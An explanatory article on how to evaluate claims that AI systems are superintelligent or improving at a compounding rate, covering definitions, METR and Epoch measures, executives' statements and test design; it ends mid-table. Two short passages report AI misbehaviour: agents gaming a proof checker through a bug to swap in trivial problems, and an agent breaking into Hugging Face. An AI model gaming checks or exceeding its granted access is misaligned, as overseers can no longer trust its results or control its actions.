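# Evidence standards for claims that an AI system is superintelligent or improving at a compounding rate

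## What the two claims say and how AI progress is measured

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by philosophers and forecasters. By 2026, company executives and commentators were applying the term to systems that already existed or that they expected within a few years. They often also claimed that AI now helps build better AI, so that progress compounds.

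The two claims need different evidence. A level claim, such as the claim that a system is superintelligent, is about how capable the system is now, and a thorough enough examination of it could settle the question. A compounding claim is that a system's gains make later gains larger or faster. Testing it requires measurements at several dates and an account of what else changed between them, because a company that doubles its spending on chips will usually get better models whether or not AI contributed to the work.

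### What counts as superintelligence

The oldest definition of superintelligence still in regular use comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later authors usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human being, however clever. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious.

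Good's "all" is stricter than Bostrom's "practically every". A machine that gifted people could still match in one intellectual activity would fail Good's definition but might pass Bostrom's. Both definitions exclude specialists, such as Wikipedia's example of Fritz, a program that plays chess much better than people do but beats them at nothing else. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His definition does allow a network of computers, so it doesn't exclude a large group of AI agents working together merely for being a group, but the group would have to show the same breadth as a single mind.

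Both men compare the machine with the best individual. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead described systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole. This is a much more demanding standard, because a machine could outdo any living physicist and still produce less physics than all physicists together.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, though writers disagree about how much lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, from November 2026, describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sets a higher bar in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, where an AGI can do anything that any person, including an expert, can do, and superintelligence is a step beyond that. Good and Bostrom add that a superintelligence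 must far surpass the best humans. A system that did every kind of desk work as well as a competent professional would be an AGI on many accounts, but it would not far surpass anyone who is good at the job.

### Either claim without the other

Good linked the two claims. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage as the origin of the present debate. Each claim supports the other less strongly than it appears to.

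Suppose a laboratory's AI assistants are no better than junior programmers. They fix bugs and launch experiments, and the team finishes its next model in ten months, down from twelve for the previous one. Assistants built on that model save more time, and the following model takes eight months. If the assistants are the cause, progress is compounding even though no system in the laboratory is superintelligent. The Indian Express describes a roughly similar arrangement at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which AI assists human researchers, who remain in control.

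If a company built a machine that fully met Good's definition, but each further gain took ten times as much computation as the one before, the level claim would be true and progress would still slow down. The machine could design its successor, but somebody would still have to build the chip factories and power stations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) challenges Good's "unquestionably" more generally. In its economic models, the explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of an input that AI cannot supply.

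### Three readings of "compounding"

People who say that AI progress compounds may mean any of three things.

The weakest is exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per period, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest. AI capability can also grow this way if a company keeps raising its spending on chips and staff, even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

In a feedback loop, what a system produces becomes an input to its next version. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and that AI has had them for a long time. Evidence that a loop exists does not show how strong it is. If each round of improvement is harder than the last, the loop may add a little to each round and then fade.

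Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger idea. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a growth rate that rises with the level already reached, while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs are held fixed. Whether a loop meets this definition depends on how much each gain speeds up the next, and they express the required amount as a mathematical threshold.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers all of this, so it does little to specify a claim. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, some for technology that has fully automated that improvement, and others for acceleration with or without full automation. Salvaggio also questions the word "self". In the laboratory above, an organisation made up of people, chips and models is improving, and it is a stretch to call that a model improving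 itself.

Two invented series, both starting at 100, show the numerical difference. One grows by 10% at each step, while the other's growth rate rises by two percentage points at each step.

| Step | Constant rate | Growth | Rising rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 123.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 133.1 | 10% | 140.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 146.4 | 10% | 162.9 | 16% |
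| 5 | 161.1 | 10% | 192.2 | 18% |

In both columns every gain is bigger than the one before, so "each advance is larger than the last" describes ordinary exponential growth just as well as acceleration. At step 2 the columns differ by less than 2%, which a measurement with a 5% error could not detect, but by step 5 they differ by 19%. Even a rising growth rate does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because if the company also enlarged its staff and computing power faster at every step, those inputs alone might account for the rising rate.

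### When an observation is evidence

An observation supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong that support is. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update the probability that the claim is true.

*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio*

An observation with a ratio of 1 does not change a belief, however impressive the observation is. No ratio can change a probability that starts at exactly zero. Good was a Bayesian, and Gizmodo recounts that he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data.

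Salvaggio reports Anthropic's claim that by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, meaning the code that goes into its working software. Before seeing this claim, a reader might think there is a 10% chance that self-sustaining acceleration is under way, a 60% chance of a real but weaker feedback loop, and a 30% chance that progress is steady growth owed almost wholly to money and chips. The reader might then judge the probability of the 80% figure to be 90%, 85% and 75% in those three cases. These probabilities are all high because computers can check code automatically, which makes coding one of the easiest skills to train into a model. A model may therefore write most of the code without the next model arriving any sooner.

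If acceleration is not happening, the probability of seeing the figure is about 82%, the weighted average of the two remaining cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.1, which raises the reader's probability of acceleration from 10% to about 11%.

These probabilities are made up, but the conclusion would change only if an 80% share were very unlikely without acceleration, and there is no obvious reason it would be. The same figure is excellent evidence for the more modest claim that a feedback loop of some strength exists, since that is true almost by definition if AI writes code that goes into its successors.

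Suppose a company held its staff, computing power and other inputs fixed over several generations of models, and capability still grew by a rising percentage. If this result has a probability of 60% under self-sustaining acceleration (the measurements might be too noisy to catch it) and 5% otherwise, the ratio is 12, and the same reader moves from 10% to 57%. Even if the claim is true, this result is less likely than the 80% code share, but it is far stronger evidence because it would be unlikely if the claim were false.

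### The time horizon

Observing growth in AI ability requires a measure, and two are widely used. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, developed one of them, the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. The original version, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

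People with relevant skills, on average about five years of experience, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times; for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a curve:

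*probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The fit gives *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the model succeeds half the time. With natural logarithms, *β* = 1 and a horizon of one hour, the formula gives a success probability of 80% for a 15-minute task and 20% for a 4-hour one.

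METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty, and notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The 50% success rate is an average over uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

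An AI's measured time horizon also depends on which people are timed on the tasks. METR's testers came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own software repairs as the people who maintained the code, so the same AI performance could yield very different horizons. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the sample of testers is too small and biased, and the tasks too contrived, to support the conclusions people draw. One of the original authors, writing for METR (2026), accepts much of this. He stands by the long-run trend but warns against reading much into any single model's value, and says that converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require separate data on how people spend their time when they work with AI.

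METR's measure also has an upper limit. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves to put an upper bound on the model's ability. In May 2026, METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a revision in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

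### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different route. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the scores that models get on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, work with Google DeepMind funding, set out the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula resembles METR's:

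*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. METR measures difficulty by how long humans take to do a task. Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' own scores, by finding the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores together. Suppose model A gets 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model B gets 60% on the hard one and has not been tested on the easy one. The fit places B above A and predicts that B would score more than 90% on the easy benchmark. Overlaps like this let Epoch compare models that have no benchmark in common, though a model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score.

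Ho and colleagues admit that the assumption that one number can describe a model is false. For example, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite great ability in its field, and that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to particular benchmarks.

The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the scale's zero and unit can be chosen freely. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum and no point that represents the best humans, so an ECI value cannot by itself support a level claim.

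The choice of scale also affects what acceleration would look like. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Models that gained 5 points every six months would therefore trace a straight line on the ECI and exponential growth on the time horizon. Because the ECI's zero is arbitrary, the fall in percentage gain from 3.8% (5 points on 130) to 3.3% (5 points on 150) would not show that growth was slowing. Acceleration would appear as a steeper line on the ECI and as a shorter doubling time on the time horizon. Reading a steeper line as acceleration assumes that ECI points are equal steps, which Epoch AI claims only "in theory". The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing comes from modelling assumptions. On that view, a bend in the line could come from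 the scale rather than the models.

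## How companies and their critics word the claims

Executives usually make their claims in a sentence or two, on podcasts, on earnings calls and in open letters. They rarely give doubling times or index points, and it is often unclear whether they mean a level of capability, a rate of improvement or both.

### Meta's letter and its town hall

In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter on the company's plans. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable", and that superintelligence was "now in sight".

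Zuckerberg's claim that Meta's systems are improving themselves asserts a feedback loop, which is modest and quite likely true. But he named no task or amount, so even a tiny gain would satisfy the claim, and nobody outside Meta could show it to be wrong. His claim that superintelligence is "in sight" is even harder to refute because it predicts a level of capability without giving a date. When Fortune (2025) covered the announcement, it called superintelligence "a vague term" and gave a definition close to Bostrom's.

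A year later, on 2 July 2026, Zuckerberg made a claim that is much easier to check. He told staff at an internal town hall that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. Reuters heard a recording, and The Straits Times published its account as *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). When Meta's leaders planned a reorganisation in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May the company laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. Zuckerberg conceded in July that these bets had not yet succeeded.

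The remark doesn't strictly contradict the letter, because the letter was about systems that improve themselves and the remark was about agents that do a company's work. The remark is more informative, though, because it compares an expectation with what happened over a stated period. Zuckerberg also forecast that Meta would start to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months. That period ends around the start of January 2027, but someone would have to decide what counts as a significant benefit before scoring the forecast.

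### "We are in the singularity"

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January. He repeated it around the end of July and added that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported both remarks and described the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution.

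Other people use "singularity" differently. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* describes a point at which AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. Marcus discusses several more meanings, including technological growth beyond human control, a merger of people and machines through brain implants, and a future that nobody can foresee. He complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has said which meaning they intend.

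Whether Altman is right depends on the definition of the singularity. If it only requires AI to help build better AI, he is right, but most of his critics would accept that this feedback loop exists. If it requires self-sustaining acceleration, he needs evidence, and his remark includes none. Axios reported that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. If the singularity requires brain implants, the claim is plainly false today. On loss of control, Marcus replies that people can still switch the systems off.

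Marcus also tests the claim about AI's current level of ability, using ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He argues that a system as good as the best humans should manage all ten, and by his own count current AI manages two at most. Marcus is a party to the bet, so his scoring deserves some of the caution he applies to chief executives. The tasks also provide little evidence about whether AI is improving at a compounding rate.

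Musk's "superhuman at many things" is true, but "many" is a long way from Bostrom's "practically every field".

In comments that The Week quotes from Business Insider, Bostrom compares entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the point of no return and notices nothing unusual. If he is right, everyday experience would be the same whether or not the singularity had arrived, so neither Altman's sense that it has arrived nor anyone else's sense that life goes on as normal would count as evidence. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but says they lack continual learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. A researcher could test that by checking whether a system gets better at a job over weeks of doing it.

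Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, said in May that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Marcus calls this wording safer, and it is, partly because it is hard to refute. The phrase implies that the singularity is ahead, but Hassabis didn't say how far away it is or how fast humanity is approaching it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Taken literally, the term describes the weakest form of compounding. Axios also reports stronger claims from Anthropic, that Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. The second claim would be testable if Anthropic gave a date for "soon". Even then, a test would show how much of the work AI does, but not whether progress is speeding up.

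Some commentators give dates. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AIs as good as the best humans at AI research were "a couple of months away". Patel also expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The first prediction could be shown wrong by early 2027, which makes it a better claim than most of those above, however likely it is to come true. AI that fulfilled the second would be AGI by Marcus's standard but would still fall short of superintelligence.

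### Google's "because of RSI"

By the autumn of 2026, much of the talk had moved from the singularity to recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the phrase's sudden popularity to an Anthropic report on the productivity of its own engineers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) jokingly suggested that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI" after the company published two pieces on the subject in September, one of which did not spell out the abbreviation.

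Google's statements became steadily more ambitious that autumn. On a podcast published on 16 September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said that a feedback loop was already visible in the company's work, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. He pointed to recent Gemini versions arriving only weeks apart as a sign that improvement might be getting faster. This is weak evidence, since a company chooses its release dates and can spread one advance over several releases. Kilpatrick also described Gemini 4 as Google's largest pre-training run so far (pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model). So if Gemini 4 is much better than its predecessor, either the feedback loop or the extra computation could explain the improvement.

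Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made the boldest statement on the October earnings call when he said he expected the next twelve months to bring "continued acceleration because of RSI", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The statement includes a deadline and a cause, and "continued" implies that acceleration has already begun, but it includes no measure of acceleration. If Gemini's benchmark scores rose at the same pace as before while releases became more frequent, Pichai could say he had been right and a critic could say he had been wrong.

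Teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used the Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to figures from the call in The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, which took them from the technology outlet Digit. The figures are evidence about uplift, meaning how much more work people complete with AI. They provide almost no evidence about recursive self-improvement, because these are product teams, and a better version of Chrome doesn't make the next Gemini model more capable.

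In a Financial Times interview in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement (RSI) with progress that had already happened. The outlets that summarised the interview disagree about how much he credited to it. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, wrote that self-improvement "is driving the recent leap" in Google's models. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reports that he attributed the progress to it only in part, and that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he said the gains came largely from investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and that he denied any big sudden change. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves,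 says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he also cited Google's computing infrastructure and custom chips among its strengths. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects that year.

Kavukcuoglu names many causes of the improvement but doesn't give the size of any of them. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) might account for most of the improvement or for a few per cent of it, and an outsider can't tell which from his statement.

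### Objections to the vocabulary

Some critics think the word "intelligence" is itself a problem. A columnist at ITWeb asks whether it means speed, recall, reasoning, understanding or sound judgement in unfamiliar situations, and worries that "superintelligence" combines all of these into one property that can simply increase. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney professors quoted in The Week, say that humans and machines are not progressing along a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

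This criticism seems right for phrases such as "smarter than us". It applies less to the definitions from Good and Bostrom, which require a machine to outperform people across whole ranges of activity. Evaluators can check whether a system beats both the best mathematicians and the best negotiators without settling what intelligence is. If AI's abilities are as uneven as Riemer and Peter say, current systems probably fail these definitions.

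Riemer and Peter also warn of "anthropomorphic seduction", in which users assume that a chatbot has a mind because it talks like a person. A security failure can then sound like an awakening. They give the example of an agent running on OpenAI's technology that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, and they blame the break-in on poor security governance at OpenAI. Marcus points out that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise and that the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The ITWeb columnist similarly objects to the phrase "gone rogue" because people gave the system its permissions and access.

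The critics are right that the break-in doesn't show a superintelligence acting on its own wishes. But the system may still be very capable, even if people were responsible for the break-in.

### Commercial motive

Salvaggio discusses Anthropic's claims about self-improvement alongside its preparations to sell shares to the public in November 2026 at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment of its research pace, published that month, and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. The stated reason for the redactions was that other companies might copy Anthropic's techniques.

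Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a summit in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. According to The Next Web, Sekhon also admitted that present revenue could not justify the spending and warned of a possible "air pocket". If the investment won't pay off unless AI learns to improve itself, everyone who has invested has a reason to say that this is happening.

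A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose an executive with shares to sell would announce acceleration 90% of the time if it were happening and 75% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which would raise a 10% belief to about 12%. These numbers are invented, but the change is similarly small for any executive who would say the same thing either way. Motive also doesn't reliably predict what people say. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies buy, but The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up".

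The companies' defenders can also point to insiders' statements and actions that seem to go against their own interest. Zuckerberg told his staff that agents had disappointed him, and Sekhon conceded that the revenue wasn't there. Anthropic let outsiders examine its research. Before releasing its Gemini 4 Carbon model, Google put it through voluntary testing that the US government had recommended, according to Search Engine Journal. Kavukcuoglu said Google would never give up human oversight completely.

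Zuckerberg's admission is probably the most informative of these statements, because few executives would invent such a disappointment, although it also helped him explain a messy reorganisation. Promises of oversight are less informative, because saying that a product needs careful guarding also implies that it is powerful. The ITWeb columnist observes that AI's potential dangers have become another reason to ask for money. METR's access to Anthropic would be better evidence if the company had not controlled what readers could see.

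Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people who expect superintelligence soon don't work for AI companies, and that some have good forecasting records. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI reached that score in July 2025. This is a fair point against dismissing the whole view as salesmanship. It is less useful for judging claims of compounding improvement, because the score doesn't show whether AI's help with research or more spending made the result come sooner.

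Williams is sceptical of the strongest predictions. He distinguishes the direction of AI's development from its speed and scale, and thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale. Most of the executives' statements give a direction but no speed or scale.

### Four slogans as testable statements

The rewordings below fill in what the slogans omit. The measures and deadlines are illustrative, and the executives have not committed themselves to them.

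| Slogan | A testable version | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "We are in the Singularity" (Musk, and Altman in similar words) | With staff, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed, each new generation of models improves by a larger percentage than the one before. | With those inputs fixed, the percentage gain stays level or shrinks. |
| AI systems are "improving themselves" (Zuckerberg) | A team using this year's model builds a successor of a set capability sooner than an equal team with the same chips and last year's model. | Over repeated trials, the two teams take equally long. |
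| "Continued acceleration because of RSI" (Pichai) | Google's best model gains more ECI points between October 2026 and October 2027 than in the previous twelve months, and added chips and staff explain only part of the difference. | The gain is no larger, or added chips and staff explain all of the difference. |
| Superintelligence is "now in sight" (Zuckerberg) | By the end of 2030, one system far outperforms the best specialists on unfamiliar work in nearly every intellectual field. | The date passes and specialists still match or beat every system in several fields. |

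## What a test of superintelligence has to show

To test a claim that one system far outperforms the best specialists in nearly every intellectual field, a tester has to choose the tasks, the people to beat and the margin that counts as "far". The tester must also decide how many fields the system may fail in, and how much time, money and help each side gets. People have made these choices well several times when testing single skills.

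### Chess, Go and protein structures

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The rules of chess defined the task and determined the winner, both sides played under the same time limits, and Kasparov was clearly the right opponent. The result is still weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, because if two equally strong players have three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two. The match showed that a computer could compete with the champion, but the evidence for superhuman chess comes from the much longer record of the stronger programs that followed.

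AlphaGo, a Go program from what is now Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1 in March 2016. A player equal to Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Around the start of 2017, a later version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, a streak that luck cannot explain, although the games were fast.

Testing protein-structure prediction took more design because the task has no opponent or rulebook. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have released the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or will soon measure, but have not published. Research groups submit predicted shapes without being able to memorise the answers in advance, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020 Google DeepMind's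 AlphaFold 2 got a median score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other group. Its rivals were teams of specialists with their own software, so it beat the best organised effort in the field and not just a person working alone.

Success in one field shows little about any other. Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

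### Which tasks

A test of general ability needs a defined population of tasks, and whoever defines it can go a long way towards deciding the result. Legg and Hutter avoided the choice by including every task that a computer can describe. They defined the universal intelligence of a system as

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

Here *π* is the system and *μ* is an environment, meaning any situation in which the system acts, observes the result and receives rewards. *V* is the total reward the system can expect in that environment. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

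The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

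No procedure can compute *K* exactly, which Legg and Hutter call the main drawback of their definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. If a change of language adds 20 bits to one environment's description, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million. The formula can rank systems in theory, but it sets no threshold for superintelligence, and nobody knows what the best humans would score.

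In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) used related mathematics to build a test that people can run. Models receive increasingly complex sequences of digits and have to predict what comes next, or write a formula or program that generates the sequence. A program that only prints the digits is a trivial answer because it captures no pattern. The researchers estimate complexity partly by running a very large number of small programs and recording their output. They argue that models will find the test hard to memorise because its sequences can always be made more complex.

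A high score on the test would still be weak evidence of superintelligence. The researchers report that their own hybrid method, which rests on the same principles as the test, beat specialised prediction models on a simplified sequence task, and nobody would call that method superintelligent. They don't expect people to do well on such tasks, so there is no strong human score to exceed, and they accept that the test misses some aspects of human cognition. The senior author also has a commercial interest, since he founded a company that applies "Superintelligence to healthcare", according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025).

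Ordinary exam questions are closer to work that people care about, but a model may have seen them in training. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, reports that GPT-4 did much better on coding problems from before its 2021 training cutoff than on later ones. She also reworded a business-school question on which a professor had given ChatGPT an A+, keeping the concept the same, and the answer was incoherent. Those models are now old, but it still makes sense to write the tasks after the model's training has ended and to use several versions of each.

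When a system exceeds human ability, its testers may not know the right answers. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls designing a practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence an "unsolved open problem". It suggests automating benchmark creation or setting open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though feedback on such goals is slow. Automated marking can also be exploited. In one experiment the paper describes, AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick.

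### Which people, and by how much

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the grades for general systems in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" system at the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The same grades can apply to a narrow system within its own field.

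A percentile means little unless the population is defined. A system could outperform the median person who has studied some law but do worse than the median practising barrister, though both are "skilled adults" in some sense. The top grade also requires no minimum margin, so a system that only slightly outperformed the best person on every task would earn it.

The framework's treatment of breadth is also coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it treats systems as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a category, "broad", between narrow and general.

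Researchers can disagree about how to grade even a system that plays only one game. The Levels framework rates AlphaGo as virtuoso, one grade below superhuman, while Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman in its domain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that existing tests do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

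Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but they measure superintelligence against a large organisation. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts can use only the technology available in 2010, partly so that they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

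This standard is much higher than Bostrom's, which is to outperform the best individual human brains. Nobody could test it directly, because the human side of the comparison would take 20,000 experts ten years, or 200,000 working years, for each problem. A tester could instead use what a real research field achieved between 2010 and 2020, but the training data of current models probably includes the results. AlphaFold 2's success at CASP, a competition in predicting protein structures, is about as close as anyone has come to such a test, and it covered only that problem.

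The margin also needs a unit. Chess has the Elo rating, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% against them. Testers could define "far above" as a lead of that size. Most intellectual work has no equivalent, and an exam with a maximum mark is a poor substitute because if the best experts already score 96%, no system can lead them by more than four percentage points.

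### How to combine strengths and weaknesses

A system may be brilliant in most fields and poor in a few, so a test needs a rule for how broad its abilities must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

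The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an established model of human abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, because a developer cannot pass by choosing a favourable subset of abilities after seeing the results. It also notes a gap in the definition, which doesn't state whether a system can qualify if it performs only when prompted.

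The score can't test for superintelligence because it stops at human level. A system twice as good as any living mathematician would still get 10% for mathematics, the maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in words taken from Bostrom. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% without being able to store any new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system should be called generally intelligent.

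Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on how testers combine its scores across domains. Suppose they test it in ten domains, score the best expert in each at 100, and agree that 150 counts as far above. The system scores 200 in eight domains and 40 in the other two. It passes if the testers average the scores, which gives 168, but fails if they require at least 150 in every domain.

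| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
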